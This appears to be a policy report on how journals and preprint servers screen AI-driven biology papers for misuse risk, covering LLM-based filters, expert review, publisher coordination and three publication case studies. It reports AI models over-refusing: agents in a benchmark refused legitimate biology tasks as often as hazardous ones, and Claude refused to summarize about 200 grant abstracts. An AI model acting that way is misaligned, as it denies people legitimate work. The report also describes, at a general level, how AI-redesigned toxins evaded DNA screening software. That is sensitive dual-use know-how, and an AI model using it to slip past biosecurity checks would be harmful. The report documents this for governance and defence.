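GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, but they can still select far too many papers. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), three AI tools searched a set of 102 articles for those that discussed a particular weather pattern. Each tool found all 18, but only 21% to 35% of the articles they selected were relevant, even though relevant articles were far more common in that set than dangerous papers would be on a preprint server.

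A filter with many false alarms can still be useful for deciding what to read first. In the third row of the table, about one flagged paper in 12 is a real concern, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. Sharma and colleagues suggest that institutional biosafety committees use such tools to set priorities for expert review. Refusing or delaying a paper because of its score alone would be much harder to justify. Automated checks for misconduct also risk false allegations, so *Guidance Needed for Using Artificial Intelligence to Screen Journal Submissions for Misconduct* (2025) recommends careful review of every suspected case.

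### What filters miss in computational papers

Sharma and colleagues looked only at titles and abstracts, although the risk of a biological AI model lies mostly in its code, weights and data. They list the omission of methods, supplements and code repositories among the study's limitations, and plan to include these materials in future work.

Their 17 criteria also fit computational work badly, because they all describe pathogens, toxins or experiments and none covers the release of a model. GPT-4.1 could still identify a prediction tool's implications for immune evasion, but nobody asked it to check what readers would be able to download.

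Software can screen the full text of papers as well as their abstracts. To find biological AI models, Epoch AI used AI to filter about 34,000 search results, first by title and abstract, then by full text. In the study of behavioral nudges, however, giving a small language model whole articles instead of only their opening parts reduced false selections but also lowered the share of relevant articles it found from 72% to 51%.

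Judging the files themselves is harder. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 invented ones with a concealed hazard, most of them with data files attached. Most of the 16 setups they tested refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, probably because the safeguards reacted to wording rather than to the biology. Some models recognized a few more hazards when asked to judge a task instead of carrying it out, but the evidence is limited because the providers' filters blocked so many requests.

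Those filters would also cause problems for a journal that used a commercial model for screening. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (Koshiba and Ida-Kimura, 2026), a study unrelated to biosecurity, used Claude to summarize 49,683 Japanese grant abstracts. Claude refused to summarize about 200 of them, on viruses and other topics with possible dual-use concerns. A screening system that skipped such papers would miss some of those that most needed review, so it should send every refusal to a person.

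A filter that cannot evaluate model weights could still flag papers that release them, so that a specialist could decide whether to test the model.

### What publishers use now

No publisher or preprint server appears to have announced using a language model to screen for dual-use risk, though publishers do use AI to look for fake papers and other misconduct. Manusights, a commercial site for authors, reviewed public documents from Springer Nature, Wiley and JMIR Publications in July 2026 and found that the publishers' automated checks differed by platform.

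ASM already checks manuscripts for dual-use risk. It has also developed an automated screening system with KGL, a publishing services company. KGL says the system assesses up to 80 indicators for each submission, in categories such as author credentials, references and images, but none of the categories it names covers misuse risk. Another company's software had raised 79 alarms on one batch from the *Journal of Virology*, and KGL rated only 12 papers as high risk after a fuller evaluation. ASM also agreed to try an AI assistant on two journals. Its developer, Hum, says it identifies a paper's main claims and methods and checks its references, but the announcement does not mention dual-use research.

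Developers of misconduct filters have a large advantage because they can learn from many known cases. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,202 retracted papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. There is no comparable public collection of papers that experts judged too dangerous to publish in full, and publishing one would be risky. Journals could instead share their past decisions confidentially with a trusted developer.

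### The example study in a filter

If the example study's abstract passes the word filter, GPT-4.1 might well give it a 3 on the criterion about making vaccines and treatments less effective, because indirect evidence counts. It might instead give it a 2, and the paper would then pass unless another criterion flagged it.

The score would probably be the same whether the group withheld its weights or posted them publicly, since abstracts rarely mention this. The filter would not receive the biosecurity statement either. A server could add that statement and the section on data and code availability to the filter's input. If the filter then flagged the paper, the specialist would know from the start what the group was withholding.

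## Finding qualified reviewers and coordinating between journals

When a filter or an editor flags a paper on a biological AI model, few people can assess its misuse risk alone. Journals find experts in different ways and rarely share what they learn.

### The expertise a review needs

A dual-use review of such a paper needs expertise in machine learning, security and the relevant biology, which is virology and immunology for a viral protein or toxicology for a toxin. Each kind of expert would ask different questions about the example study.

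| Expertise | Questions about the example study | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and immunology | How much would weaker antibody binding matter to people who are already immune? | Treating every high score as a dangerous variant |
| Machine learning | Does the model work on other viruses? Could an outsider rebuild it from public data? | Accepting restrictions on the weights that achieve little |
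| Security | Who might misuse the model, and what would they still lack? Do public tools already offer the same help? | Judging the model only by its worst imaginable use |

The experts also need to talk to each other. A virologist who overestimates the model's accuracy will overestimate the risk, and a machine learning specialist can confirm the accuracy without knowing whether it matters in a real infection.

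Journals usually choose editors for their knowledge of the journal's own field, so few editors have all three kinds of expertise. Most also have little experience of refusing risky papers. Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya (2020) write in *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject submissions on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar problem at universities, where US rules regularly require members of research ethics committees to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of studies far outside their expertise. Smith and Sandbrink think the shortage of people who understand biological risks may be a key obstacle to reform.

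Qualified reviewers can still disagree. Godbold and colleagues' three specialists disagreed on seven of 22 virus studies. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) calls data on reviewers' judgments critical to improving the process. Journals could collect some of this data with little effort by asking each adviser for a written opinion before the advisers discuss a paper. They would then learn how much a decision depends on which advisers they ask.

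### Committees, lists of advisers and informal calls

A standing committee like ASM's suits a publisher that receives many papers on pathogens, because the committee's members see enough cases to learn from them. A journal that gets one worrying paper every few years could hardly justify the effort of running one.

Other journals find advisers for each paper. *Science* has relied on outside volunteers, and Springer Nature's policy allows a separate peer review of the dual-use risk. An editor can choose these advisers to suit the paper, adding a machine learning specialist if it describes a model. But the editor has to realize that this expertise is missing, and the best-qualified volunteer may be too busy or compete with the authors.

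Informal calls are the fastest way to find reviewers. bioRxiv's staff found their pandemic advisers this way, but an editor without similar contacts would not know whom to call.

Minari and colleagues want more journals to invite comments from experts and stakeholders in several disciplines and publish them with the paper. This would help other editors learn, but it could also be dangerous, since a good dual-use review may explain how to misuse the research more clearly than the paper does. A journal could instead publish the advisers' fields and conclusions and keep their reasoning private.

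Smith and Sandbrink raise the same difficulty in a proposal to involve biosecurity experts much earlier. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's introduction and methods before the work begins and promises to publish the results whatever they are. An editor could assign a biosecurity expert alongside the usual reviewers, and the expert could suggest a safer design or advise against the study. This would be a good use of scarce experts because the researchers could still change their plans. However, the format was designed for testing hypotheses, and Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that risky biology more often involves exploration or building tools. Most biological AI models are tools, so the format may not suit them.

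Advisers may also have to check whether claims of danger are true. Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with badly documented or fabricated data might invent a security concern to avoid sharing the data. They suggest that people or organizations with the right expertise could examine the withheld material for journals, and that funders interested in biosecurity could pay for these checks.

### The WHO meeting of September 2025

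On September 30, 2025, WHO brought together major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare how they handle dual-use research. According to WHO, they reviewed practices such as asking authors to declare risks, consulting experts and referring difficult cases to a higher level. They also discussed the effects of AI, researchers' limited awareness of misuse and the growing complexity of risk assessment.

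One obstacle was that organizations define dual-use research differently, so careful editors could treat the same paper differently without any of them making a mistake. An editor who applied the 2026 US policy to the example study would find no dangerous gain-of-function research, because nobody plans an experiment, while one who used UKRI's examples would find a listed misuse risk. Under Springer Nature's test, the answer would depend on whether someone could directly misapply the predictions.

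Participants at the meeting also identified alternative publication routes as a weakness. Authors can publish elsewhere, so a strict journal may put effort into a careful review that does not prevent the work's release.

WHO reports that the meeting's main conclusions were the need for more consistent assessment, more expertise in emerging fields, better education, stronger management of sensitive data and code, and continued collaboration between publishers, editors, WHO and others. These aims are sensible, but the listed conclusions don't include a shared panel, warning system or deadline.

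Four months later, WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) said there was still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of such research. Many journals assess manuscripts voluntarily, but not consistently. WHO offers publishers a checklist as part of its wider framework. It also has a technical advisory group on dual-use research that helps it advise governments and others on managing biological risks, which is a very different job from reviewing individual manuscripts.

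### How publishers cooperate against fraud

Publishers already cooperate closely against fraud, particularly by paper mills. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) has 106 publisher members with more than 14,500 journals, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report from STM, the main trade association of scientific publishers. COPE publishes flowcharts for handling different kinds of misconduct and runs forums where editors can discuss difficult cases without their remarks being attributed to them.

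STM runs the Integrity Hub, a shared system that checks manuscripts for signs of fraud. According to STM (2026), which cites publishers' data from September 2025, more than 50 publishers use it to screen 200,000 papers a month and stop about 1,000 (0.5%) for suspected paper mill activity. Publishers sign a legal agreement and pay fees based on how many manuscripts they receive. Each publisher decides what to do with a warning.

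The Hub can also detect when authors have sent the same paper to two publishers at once. *A community-driven boost for research integrity*, an article on Elsevier's website, reports that the service began as a pilot in October 2023. By May 2024, 12 publishers were using it to check 35,000 manuscripts a month, and about 1% were duplicates. The service keeps submissions confidential, which matters for any system that tracks dangerous papers between journals.

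Some large publishers now have integrity teams of more than 100 people, while smaller ones get much of their expertise through COPE and the Hub. Small journals have no comparable place to get advice on misuse risk.

### Four ways to coordinate dual-use review

Journals and preprint servers could coordinate in four main ways, each with different problems. They could consult a shared expert panel, adopt common criteria, notify each other when they refuse a paper, or agree to hold a paper that one of them has flagged.

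| Test | Shared panel | Common criteria | Notice of refusal | Hold at all major preprint servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Members read unpublished work, possibly by competitors | No manuscript changes hands | Other editors learn of a private submission | Several servers learn of a private submission |
| Competition law | Low risk if journals remain free to ignore the advice | Low risk if voluntary | Higher risk if journals then refuse the paper together | Higher risk, because servers agree in advance not to post |
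| Liability | Authors may blame the panel for a refusal | Little | Authors may allege defamation | Authors may allege defamation |
| Delay | Days to months, depending on how the panel works | Little | Little, unless the next journal waits for an explanation | Probably months |
| Bias against some countries | Depends on who sits on the panel | Depends on who writes the criteria | Editors may distrust later papers from the same laboratory | Authors without well-known institutions may find a flag harder to remove |
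| Spread of error | Every journal that asks gets the same bad advice | Every journal overlooks the same risk | Later editors defer to the first | One false flag blocks the paper widely |

### A shared panel and common criteria

In 2011, *Science* and *Nature* in effect shared a review panel when editors asked the NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, about the two bird flu papers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It thought the security risks outweighed the possible benefits for treatments, vaccines and monitoring of wild birds. The board reversed this advice the next year.

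Because both journals relied on one board, editors at each journal did not have to worry that the other was applying a looser standard. But one group's opinion then affected both papers, and its unanimous vote did not guarantee that the advice would last. A panel would be safer if it reported disagreements, let authors respond and left the decision to the journal. For the hardest cases, an editor could also ask a second group that had not seen the first group's opinion.

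The panel would need to see only a few papers. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a national advisory panel for complex or contentious cases at research institutions, with a faster process for low-risk projects. Journals could use a panel in the same way. Its members should include machine learning specialists from the start, since a panel of mostly virologists would have the same weakness as existing committees.

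Membership would also affect whether authors trusted the panel. The NSABB is a US government board, yet one of the bird flu papers came from a Dutch laboratory and *Nature* is a British journal. Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024) argue in *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries* that people from outside virology and outside the United States should help shape US rules on such research. Their argument applies at least as well to a panel that advises international journals.

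The panel could reduce bias by first reading a paper without the authors' names. This would work better for a computational study than for a laboratory one, because a released model's capabilities do not depend on who built it. If the authors proposed to control access to the model themselves, the panel would later need to know their institution.

Common criteria are easier to introduce than arrangements that require journals to share manuscripts. Journals could start with WHO's checklist, RAND's framework for disclosure decisions (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) or the Dutch Dual-Use Quickscan. They could use the criteria only to decide which papers need expert review.

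Journals adopting a common screening form would have to add questions about computational work, such as whether the authors are releasing model weights and how the model compares with public tools. Otherwise, the journals would be more consistent but would all miss the same risks. Someone would also have to update the questions regularly, because a model that is unusual one year may be ordinary the next.

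### Warning other journals

A journal that refuses a dangerous paper might want to warn other journals. COPE's guidance on misconduct illustrates the difficulties. Yentis, in *Sharing of Information Among Editors-in-Chief Regarding Possible Misconduct* (2015), advises editors to question the author first, and to contact other editors only if the author doesn't respond adequately or if more than one journal seems to be involved. They should then share as few facts as possible, avoid speculation, and state that they are not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Yentis also advises journals to warn authors in their guidelines that editors may share information about them in this way.

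Even with these precautions, authors under suspicion often allege defamation, and COPE says its guidance offers no legal protection. A warning about misuse risk would be harder to justify, because COPE's exception to confidentiality covers suspected misconduct, and honestly reporting a dangerous result is not misconduct. The editor also rarely knows where the authors will submit next. Writing to every journal would reach the right one, but it would also tell hundreds of people that a dangerous manuscript exists.

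Journals could solve part of this problem by asking authors at submission whether another journal or server has raised a dual-use concern about the paper. Honest authors would disclose any such concern. If the group behind the example study had withdrawn its paper from an ASM journal rather than remove a table, the next editor would know to ask about that table.

The Hub's duplicate check might help with authors who did not answer honestly. A journal could register a confidential flag on a manuscript it refused. Only a journal that later received a closely matching manuscript would see the flag, which would contain a request to contact the first editor but no explanation of the danger. Publishers would need to adapt the service, which looks for simultaneous submissions, and extend their legal agreement to cover misuse risk. The check could still miss a substantially rewritten paper.

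### Holding a flagged preprint

Smith and Sandbrink suggest that preprint servers agree not to post a paper that another server has flagged as potentially concerning until it has been "appropriately peer reviewed". They think this is feasible because there are few prominent servers, and they name bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and preprints.org. An agreement among these would need far fewer parties than one among journals. openRxiv runs bioRxiv and medRxiv and could begin with those.

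The main danger of a common hold is that one server's hasty decision would apply at all of them. bioRxiv's volunteers usually have a day or two to screen a paper, and turning one away now does limited harm because the authors can try another server. A common hold could delay the paper for months. This would matter most during an outbreak, when vaccine designers might need a new model within days. The servers would therefore need a quick appeal to someone with relevant expertise, and a rule that a hold ends after a fixed time unless an expert confirms the concern.

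Peer reviewers would also have to assess misuse risk. If they checked only whether the results were correct, the hold would end without anyone having examined the risk that prompted it.

Authors could still choose a server outside the agreement. Smith and Sandbrink expect that funders, institutions and possibly journals would have to encourage them to use servers with proper screening.

### Competition law

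Publishers compete with each other, so any agreement about which papers to accept could raise questions under competition law. Even ethical guidelines can lead to a lawsuit. In 2024, the neuroscientist Lucina Uddin sued six large publishers and the trade association STM in the US. She argued that STM's ethical guidelines amounted to an illegal agreement not to pay peer reviewers and to prevent authors from submitting a paper to several journals at once.

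A federal judge dismissed the case on January 30, 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive, because he saw the principles as guidance on best practice rather than direct evidence of a conspiracy. The researchers appealed. In June, the American Antitrust Institute (2026) asked the appeals court to reverse the decision, arguing that STM's members had explicitly agreed to follow the principles and that courts have repeatedly treated ethical principles as binding agreements.

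The case is not about biosecurity, and a court might well view a safety measure more favorably than a rule that keeps reviewers unpaid. But it suggests that publishers should avoid promising to refuse whatever another publisher refuses. They would face less legal risk if they shared advice or warnings and then decided independently, as they do with the Integrity Hub. Deciding independently would also limit the spread of errors, since a second editor could conclude that the first was wrong.

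### Limits of the fraud model

Editors could use confidential forums like COPE's to discuss old dual-use cases, after removing the details that made the papers dangerous. Small publishers could share the cost of dual-use review through fees like the Hub's. Some publishers check a manuscript for signs of fraud when it arrives, after revision and again before acceptance. Checking for misuse risk at the same stages would help editors notice when authors add code or model weights late in the process.

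Fraud detection also depends on conditions that dual-use review lacks. Paper mills sell many similar manuscripts, so each publisher that joins the Hub makes patterns easier to find. Dangerous papers are rare and may have little in common, and a larger collection of them would itself be a security risk. Even for fraud detection, STM says publishers need better ways to manage false alarms.

Publishers also rely on outsiders who find fraud after publication and often discuss it openly on sites such as PubPeer. Similar discussion of a dangerous paper could lead more people to the information before anyone removed it. Publishers can take months or years to investigate a complex fraud case, and a correction or retraction is still useful after that long. But most of the chance to limit access to a released sequence or set of model weights would be gone by then. A shared panel would therefore need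 experts on call and funding to pay them.

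## Publication decisions on AI design papers, case by case

Most decisions about risky papers stay confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a journal or server handled one well. More is known about three papers on AI design, mainly because their authors have talked about them. The earliest is about chemistry, but people who worry about biological models still cite it.

### A drug-design model turned toward toxic molecules

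Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new medicines. The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company's researchers to its 2021 conference on new technologies. According to *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022), the laboratory asked them in the invitation to consider security concerns in their field.

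The researchers began with a thought experiment and then ran it on a computer, setting their software to look for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, it had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The researchers did not make any of them.

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company wrote up the result with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022 as a three-page comment, a format for arguing a point rather than reporting research in full. The authors outlined the exercise but did not list the molecules.

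"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" thanked people at the conference for feedback, but there is no sign that Nature Machine Intelligence asked for a separate security review. The journal named two peer reviewers, Gisbert Schneider, who works on computational drug design, and Carina Prunkl, who studies the ethics of AI. Two of the paper's authors, Lentzos and Invernizzi, provided the expertise on weapons. Invernizzi contributed in a personal capacity, so his name on the paper did not mean that the Swiss government had approved it.

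Screening at the funding stage would probably not have caught this experiment. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the company's machine learning software, but a reviewer reading a proposal for drug-discovery tools would have had little reason to expect the experiment.

Leaving out the molecules gave only limited protection. The idea itself was probably the most useful part for a malicious reader, and the authors published the comment to spread that idea among their colleagues. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

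Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, did not accept the warning, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an unreasonable specter and remarking that the world already has enough such weapons. This objection also weakens the case against publication. If new toxic molecules would add little to the existing danger, a short article about them did little harm, although its warning was also less urgent than it sounded.

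The comment became a standard reference. Ekins later presented it to the US National Academies in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, and NeurIPS put it on the reading list for its Code of Ethics. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, still used the result to illustrate the risk of AI-designed weapons, but noted that many scientists think current safeguards are sufficient.

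### Microsoft's warning to DNA companies

Scientists who design a protein on a computer usually order the matching DNA from a specialist company. Many of these companies use software to check whether an order resembles something dangerous. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, tested this software while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI tools could redesign a well-known toxin so that the software usually failed to recognize it. They worked only on computers, so they did not show that the redesigned proteins would be toxic.

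Horvitz and Wittmann first showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to a workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

On a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalled that a White House biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computing, a zero day is a flaw that a system's defenders don't yet know about. Security researchers who find one often tell whoever can fix it and publish only after the repair. Horvitz's team did the same, and formed a response group with DNA companies and experts on their checking software.

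Wittmann said that all the major checking systems had a first fix within a week or two. The group then tested a much larger set of 72 proteins to make sure the fix worked for more than the original toxin. In about July 2024, it gave details of the flaw and the fix to members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organizations in 10 countries.

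The companies therefore learned of the problem and received a solution at the same time, several months before the first public version of the study. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board and co-authored the study, said members were grateful. DNA companies outside the consortium may have learned of the problem later.

Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that, after the companies updated their software, an average of 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still passed four commonly used systems. The paper's authors therefore still had a reason to withhold details.

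### Almost two years of deciding what to publish

Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two. The team then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release the rest.

The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could reproduce the results and build better defenses. Others thought nobody should ever share such information, because misuse could be catastrophic. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author at the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), concluded that biotechnology has no consensus on handling information hazards.

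The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* came out in December 2024 with many details missing. When the authors submitted the work to *Science*, they again withheld sensitive material and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of it. Horvitz said there was "an obvious tension in the air" among the reviewers about what to do.

The reviewers' request was reasonable. The authors claimed to have found a flaw and largely repaired it, and other scientists need the sequences and test results to check either claim properly. But the same material could help someone find the remaining gaps.

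Wittmann and colleagues proposed to publish *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) and give qualified researchers access to the sensitive files through IBBIS. The journal agreed, and the article appeared on October 2, 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. It credits three editors, including Valda Vinson, who had raised the question of risky coronavirus research with preprint servers in 2020.

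Peer review led the authors to release more information. Alexanian said that readers who compared the preprint with the *Science* article would see "a lot of information got added back in". The authors had considered whether publishing each item would increase the risk, given the tools anyone could already use, which allowed them to publish details they might have withheld if they had only asked whether an item sounded dangerous.

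The long delay probably did little harm to security, because the companies already had the fix. But it kept data from other researchers who might have improved the defenses. Diggans pointed out that the AI tools in the study were two years old by the time it appeared. He would like someone to repeat the test about every six months, which would be impossible if each round took this long to publish.

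One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which gathers expert comments for journalists, thought it mattered most that somebody had recognized the problem early. The scientist added that predicting which newly invented proteins might be dangerous would be harder.

### Who can get the withheld data

IBBIS holds the restricted material in three tiers. Alexanian described them in order of how much they might help someone who wanted to cause harm:

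- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the companies' software flagged
- the code for producing and testing them

Applicants state who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. They need to be affiliated with a recognizable institution or give a good explanation of why they are not. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive.

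The designers based the process on the checks that DNA companies make on their customers. Alexanian said they had thought less about "what gets you in" than "what gets you out", meaning that most applicants with a legitimate reason should be approved. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and can challenge them, which should help researchers at small or little-known institutions.

The arrangement also deals with two common weaknesses of managed access. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program indefinitely, so it should not close when a grant ends. The rules allow IBBIS to lift restrictions when the risk falls, and to pass the files to another trusted organization if it can no longer look after them.

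Live Science describes IBBIS as a neutral third party, but one of its technical leads co-wrote the paper and Microsoft pays for the data-access program. The committee may still be fair, but a researcher who wants the data to challenge the paper might prefer reviewers with no connection to it. The promise not to disclose the data could also make it harder for that researcher to publish evidence of an error.

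Most of the public detail comes from people who helped design the process, and they described it just after it opened. It was too early to know how many people would apply, how long they would wait or how many the committee would refuse.

Other groups may copy this arrangement. Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing a similar one with people who had other hazardous data from biological AI. She also wants AI developers to have a regular way, before a paper comes out, to warn those who need to respond. The Microsoft team had to arrange this itself, and it had advantages that few university groups share, including contacts in the White House and money for an endowment.

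### Viruses with AI-designed genomes

On September 17, 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced a preprint on the first working viruses with genomes designed by AI. They used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Doctors hope to use phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

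The researchers had taken their main precautions before they wrote the paper. King (2025), the first author, explained on social media that they chose phages partly because they are safe to test. King and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the later journal version, describe several safeguards:

- They based their designs on a thoroughly studied natural phage, and tested them on a harmless strain of bacteria.
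- They worked at the biosafety level normally required for such organisms, with some extra precautions.
- Some of them had helped to develop Evo 2, whose training data excluded viruses that infect people.

The first two safeguards made the experiment itself safe but do not restrict what other people can do with the method. Leaving viruses out of the training data was meant to restrict that, but further training can partly undo the exclusion.

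King and colleagues also advise future groups to consult safety and security professionals throughout a project. They do not name any they consulted themselves when they discuss safeguards, which makes their discussion less informative than a good biosecurity statement should be.

The team that designed the phage genomes released far more than Urbina's or Wittmann's group. The training data, code, weights of the specially trained models and finished genomes are all in public repositories, and other scientists can request the physical materials. The paper's data and code statement mentions no checks on users. The release makes the work easy to reproduce, and the argument for openness is much stronger for phages than for viruses that infect people.

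The project's funders probably did little to encourage restrictions. Brian Hie, who led it, had support from funders including the Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Schmidt Sciences, whose published rules contain little about misuse.

### From bioRxiv to *Science*

bioRxiv does not normally explain why it has posted a paper, so what its screeners thought of this one is unknown. Phages do not infect people, so an Affiliate could reasonably have approved the paper without further discussion.

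The harder question was whether the method could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Answering it would have required understanding what Evo 2 could do after further training, and perhaps running tests, which a volunteer could not have done in the time available. bioRxiv has not said publicly that it consulted outside advisers or considered declining the paper.

The authors had submitted the paper to *Science* on September 12, five days before they announced the preprint. *Science* accepted it on June 2, 2026, and published it on August 6, almost 11 months after submission. The journal could still ask for changes during that time, but the preprint had already made the method public for more than eight months by the time *Science* accepted the paper.

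The authors revised their discussion of safety while the journal was considering the paper. The revised version cites the Microsoft study, published in October 2025, and Bloomfield and colleagues' February 2026 proposal on pathogen data. Reviewers or editors may have asked for these additions, or the authors may have updated the passage on their own initiative.

*Science* also published a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They warned that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not," according to the news site Common Dreams. Like the editorials that journals have published with other risky papers, the commentary did not limit what readers could download.

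### Reactions to the open release

The preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* drew criticism soon after it appeared. Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, said in *AI-designed viruses created for the first time* (2025) that the experiments raised serious questions about risks to health and the environment. Outsiders could also post scientific reviews of the preprint, and its record lists one on the review site PREreview.

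The journal version drew much wider attention. In the *New York Times*, Zimmer (2026) described the medical hopes for the technology and the possibility that someone could eventually use it to invent dangerous pathogens. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) called for several layers of defense before AI-enabled biological weapons become clearly feasible.

Other scientists were less worried. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, rated the risk lower than that of ordinary language models. He pointed out that researchers had to test the designs one by one in a laboratory, and that few worked. Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy in New Zealand, added that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, so natural evolution may have improved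 on the AI's designs.

These are good reasons not to exaggerate the result, but they reflect the technology at the time of the study. The success rate could rise, and an expert told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses will develop.

*AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. But it also says the open release of Evo 2 makes it harder to control how people use such tools.

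Most of this debate was about the technology and its governance. bioRxiv's decision to post the paper received little attention, although the server was the last organization that could have examined the paper before it became public.

### Other decisions in 2026

The *Science* version of the phage paper is the clearest example of a publication decision on AI design in 2026. There appear to be no prominent public reports of a journal or server refusing, delaying or cutting an AI design paper that year because of misuse risk.

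The lack of publicly known refusals is weak evidence that no journal has refused a dangerous paper. A journal has good reason not to publicize such a refusal, and the researchers may not want to either. In the Microsoft study, the team found the flaw in 2023, and the public learned about it more than a year later. If a journal began a similar process in 2026, outsiders might not hear of it until 2027 or 2028.

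### Who made the decisive choice

| | Toxic molecules (Urbina) | DNA-order checks (Wittmann) | Phage genomes (King) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A short comment with the general result | The full article, with more detail than the preprint | The article, code, weights, training data and genomes |
| Withheld | The molecules | Redesigned sequences, detailed test results and code, available through IBBIS | Nothing, according to the data and code statement |
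| Known advice | Participants at a security conference | Government, DNA companies, biosecurity and policy experts | No security advisers named in the discussion of safeguards |
| Time | Published the year after the conference | About two years from discovery to journal | Five days from journal submission to announcing the preprint, and almost 11 months to the journal version |
| Main criticism | The threat was exaggerated | Experts disagreed over whether to share more or less | Open tools are spreading faster than rules to govern them |
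| Decisive choice | Authors | Authors, then authors and journal together | Authors |

Urbina and his coauthors decided what to leave out, so the version the journal published was already fairly safe. An editor could have rejected the paper, but could hardly have made it much safer without removing its main point.

*Science* had more influence over the Microsoft paper. Its reviewers did not simply accept the omission of sensitive details, and its editors agreed to an unusual form of access. But the journal had this choice only because the authors had kept the files private for two years. If they had posted everything with the first draft in 2023, *Science* could have done little except comment on it.

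The most important decisions about the phage paper came before it reached bioRxiv. Evo 2's developers chose which viruses to exclude from the training data and released the model openly, and King and colleagues then chose to design phages. bioRxiv could have delayed the paper but had no control over a model that was already public, and *Science* could not have made the preprint private again by rejecting the paper.

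All three groups considered misuse and discussed it in their papers, which is partly why so much is known about these cases. It also makes the cases a poor guide to what happens when authors don't notice a risk and a server or journal has to recognize it without their help.

For the group behind the example study, the Microsoft paper is the most useful precedent. The group could propose access through an independent organization and point out that *Science* has already accepted this arrangement. The group would have to work out in advance who would pay for it. It could not wait for a repair, as Microsoft did, because no software update would make a model of immune escape safe to release.

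## How often screening changes what is published

The publicly known cases show what authors and editors can do about a risky paper, but not how often screening changes what is published. That depends on how many journals have a written policy, how many manuscripts editors flag, and how many of those they change or refuse. A journal can have a policy and never use it, or flag several papers a year and publish them all unchanged.

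### Journals with a written policy

For a survey published in 2011, the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues contacted a random sample of 400 life science journals. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 155 replied. Of those, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. Editors who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. If none of the other 245 journals had a policy, the share among all 400 journals was only 3%.

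Some editors did not understand the question well enough to give a reliable count. One had reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use research but had never heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

Another survey from about the same time covered 127 editors-in-chief. In a summary for the National Academies, Elisa Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, reported that only 11 of the editors (8.7%) said their journal had a written policy, and that nine in ten journals without a policy had no plans to develop one. Yet nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity threats when reviewing manuscripts.

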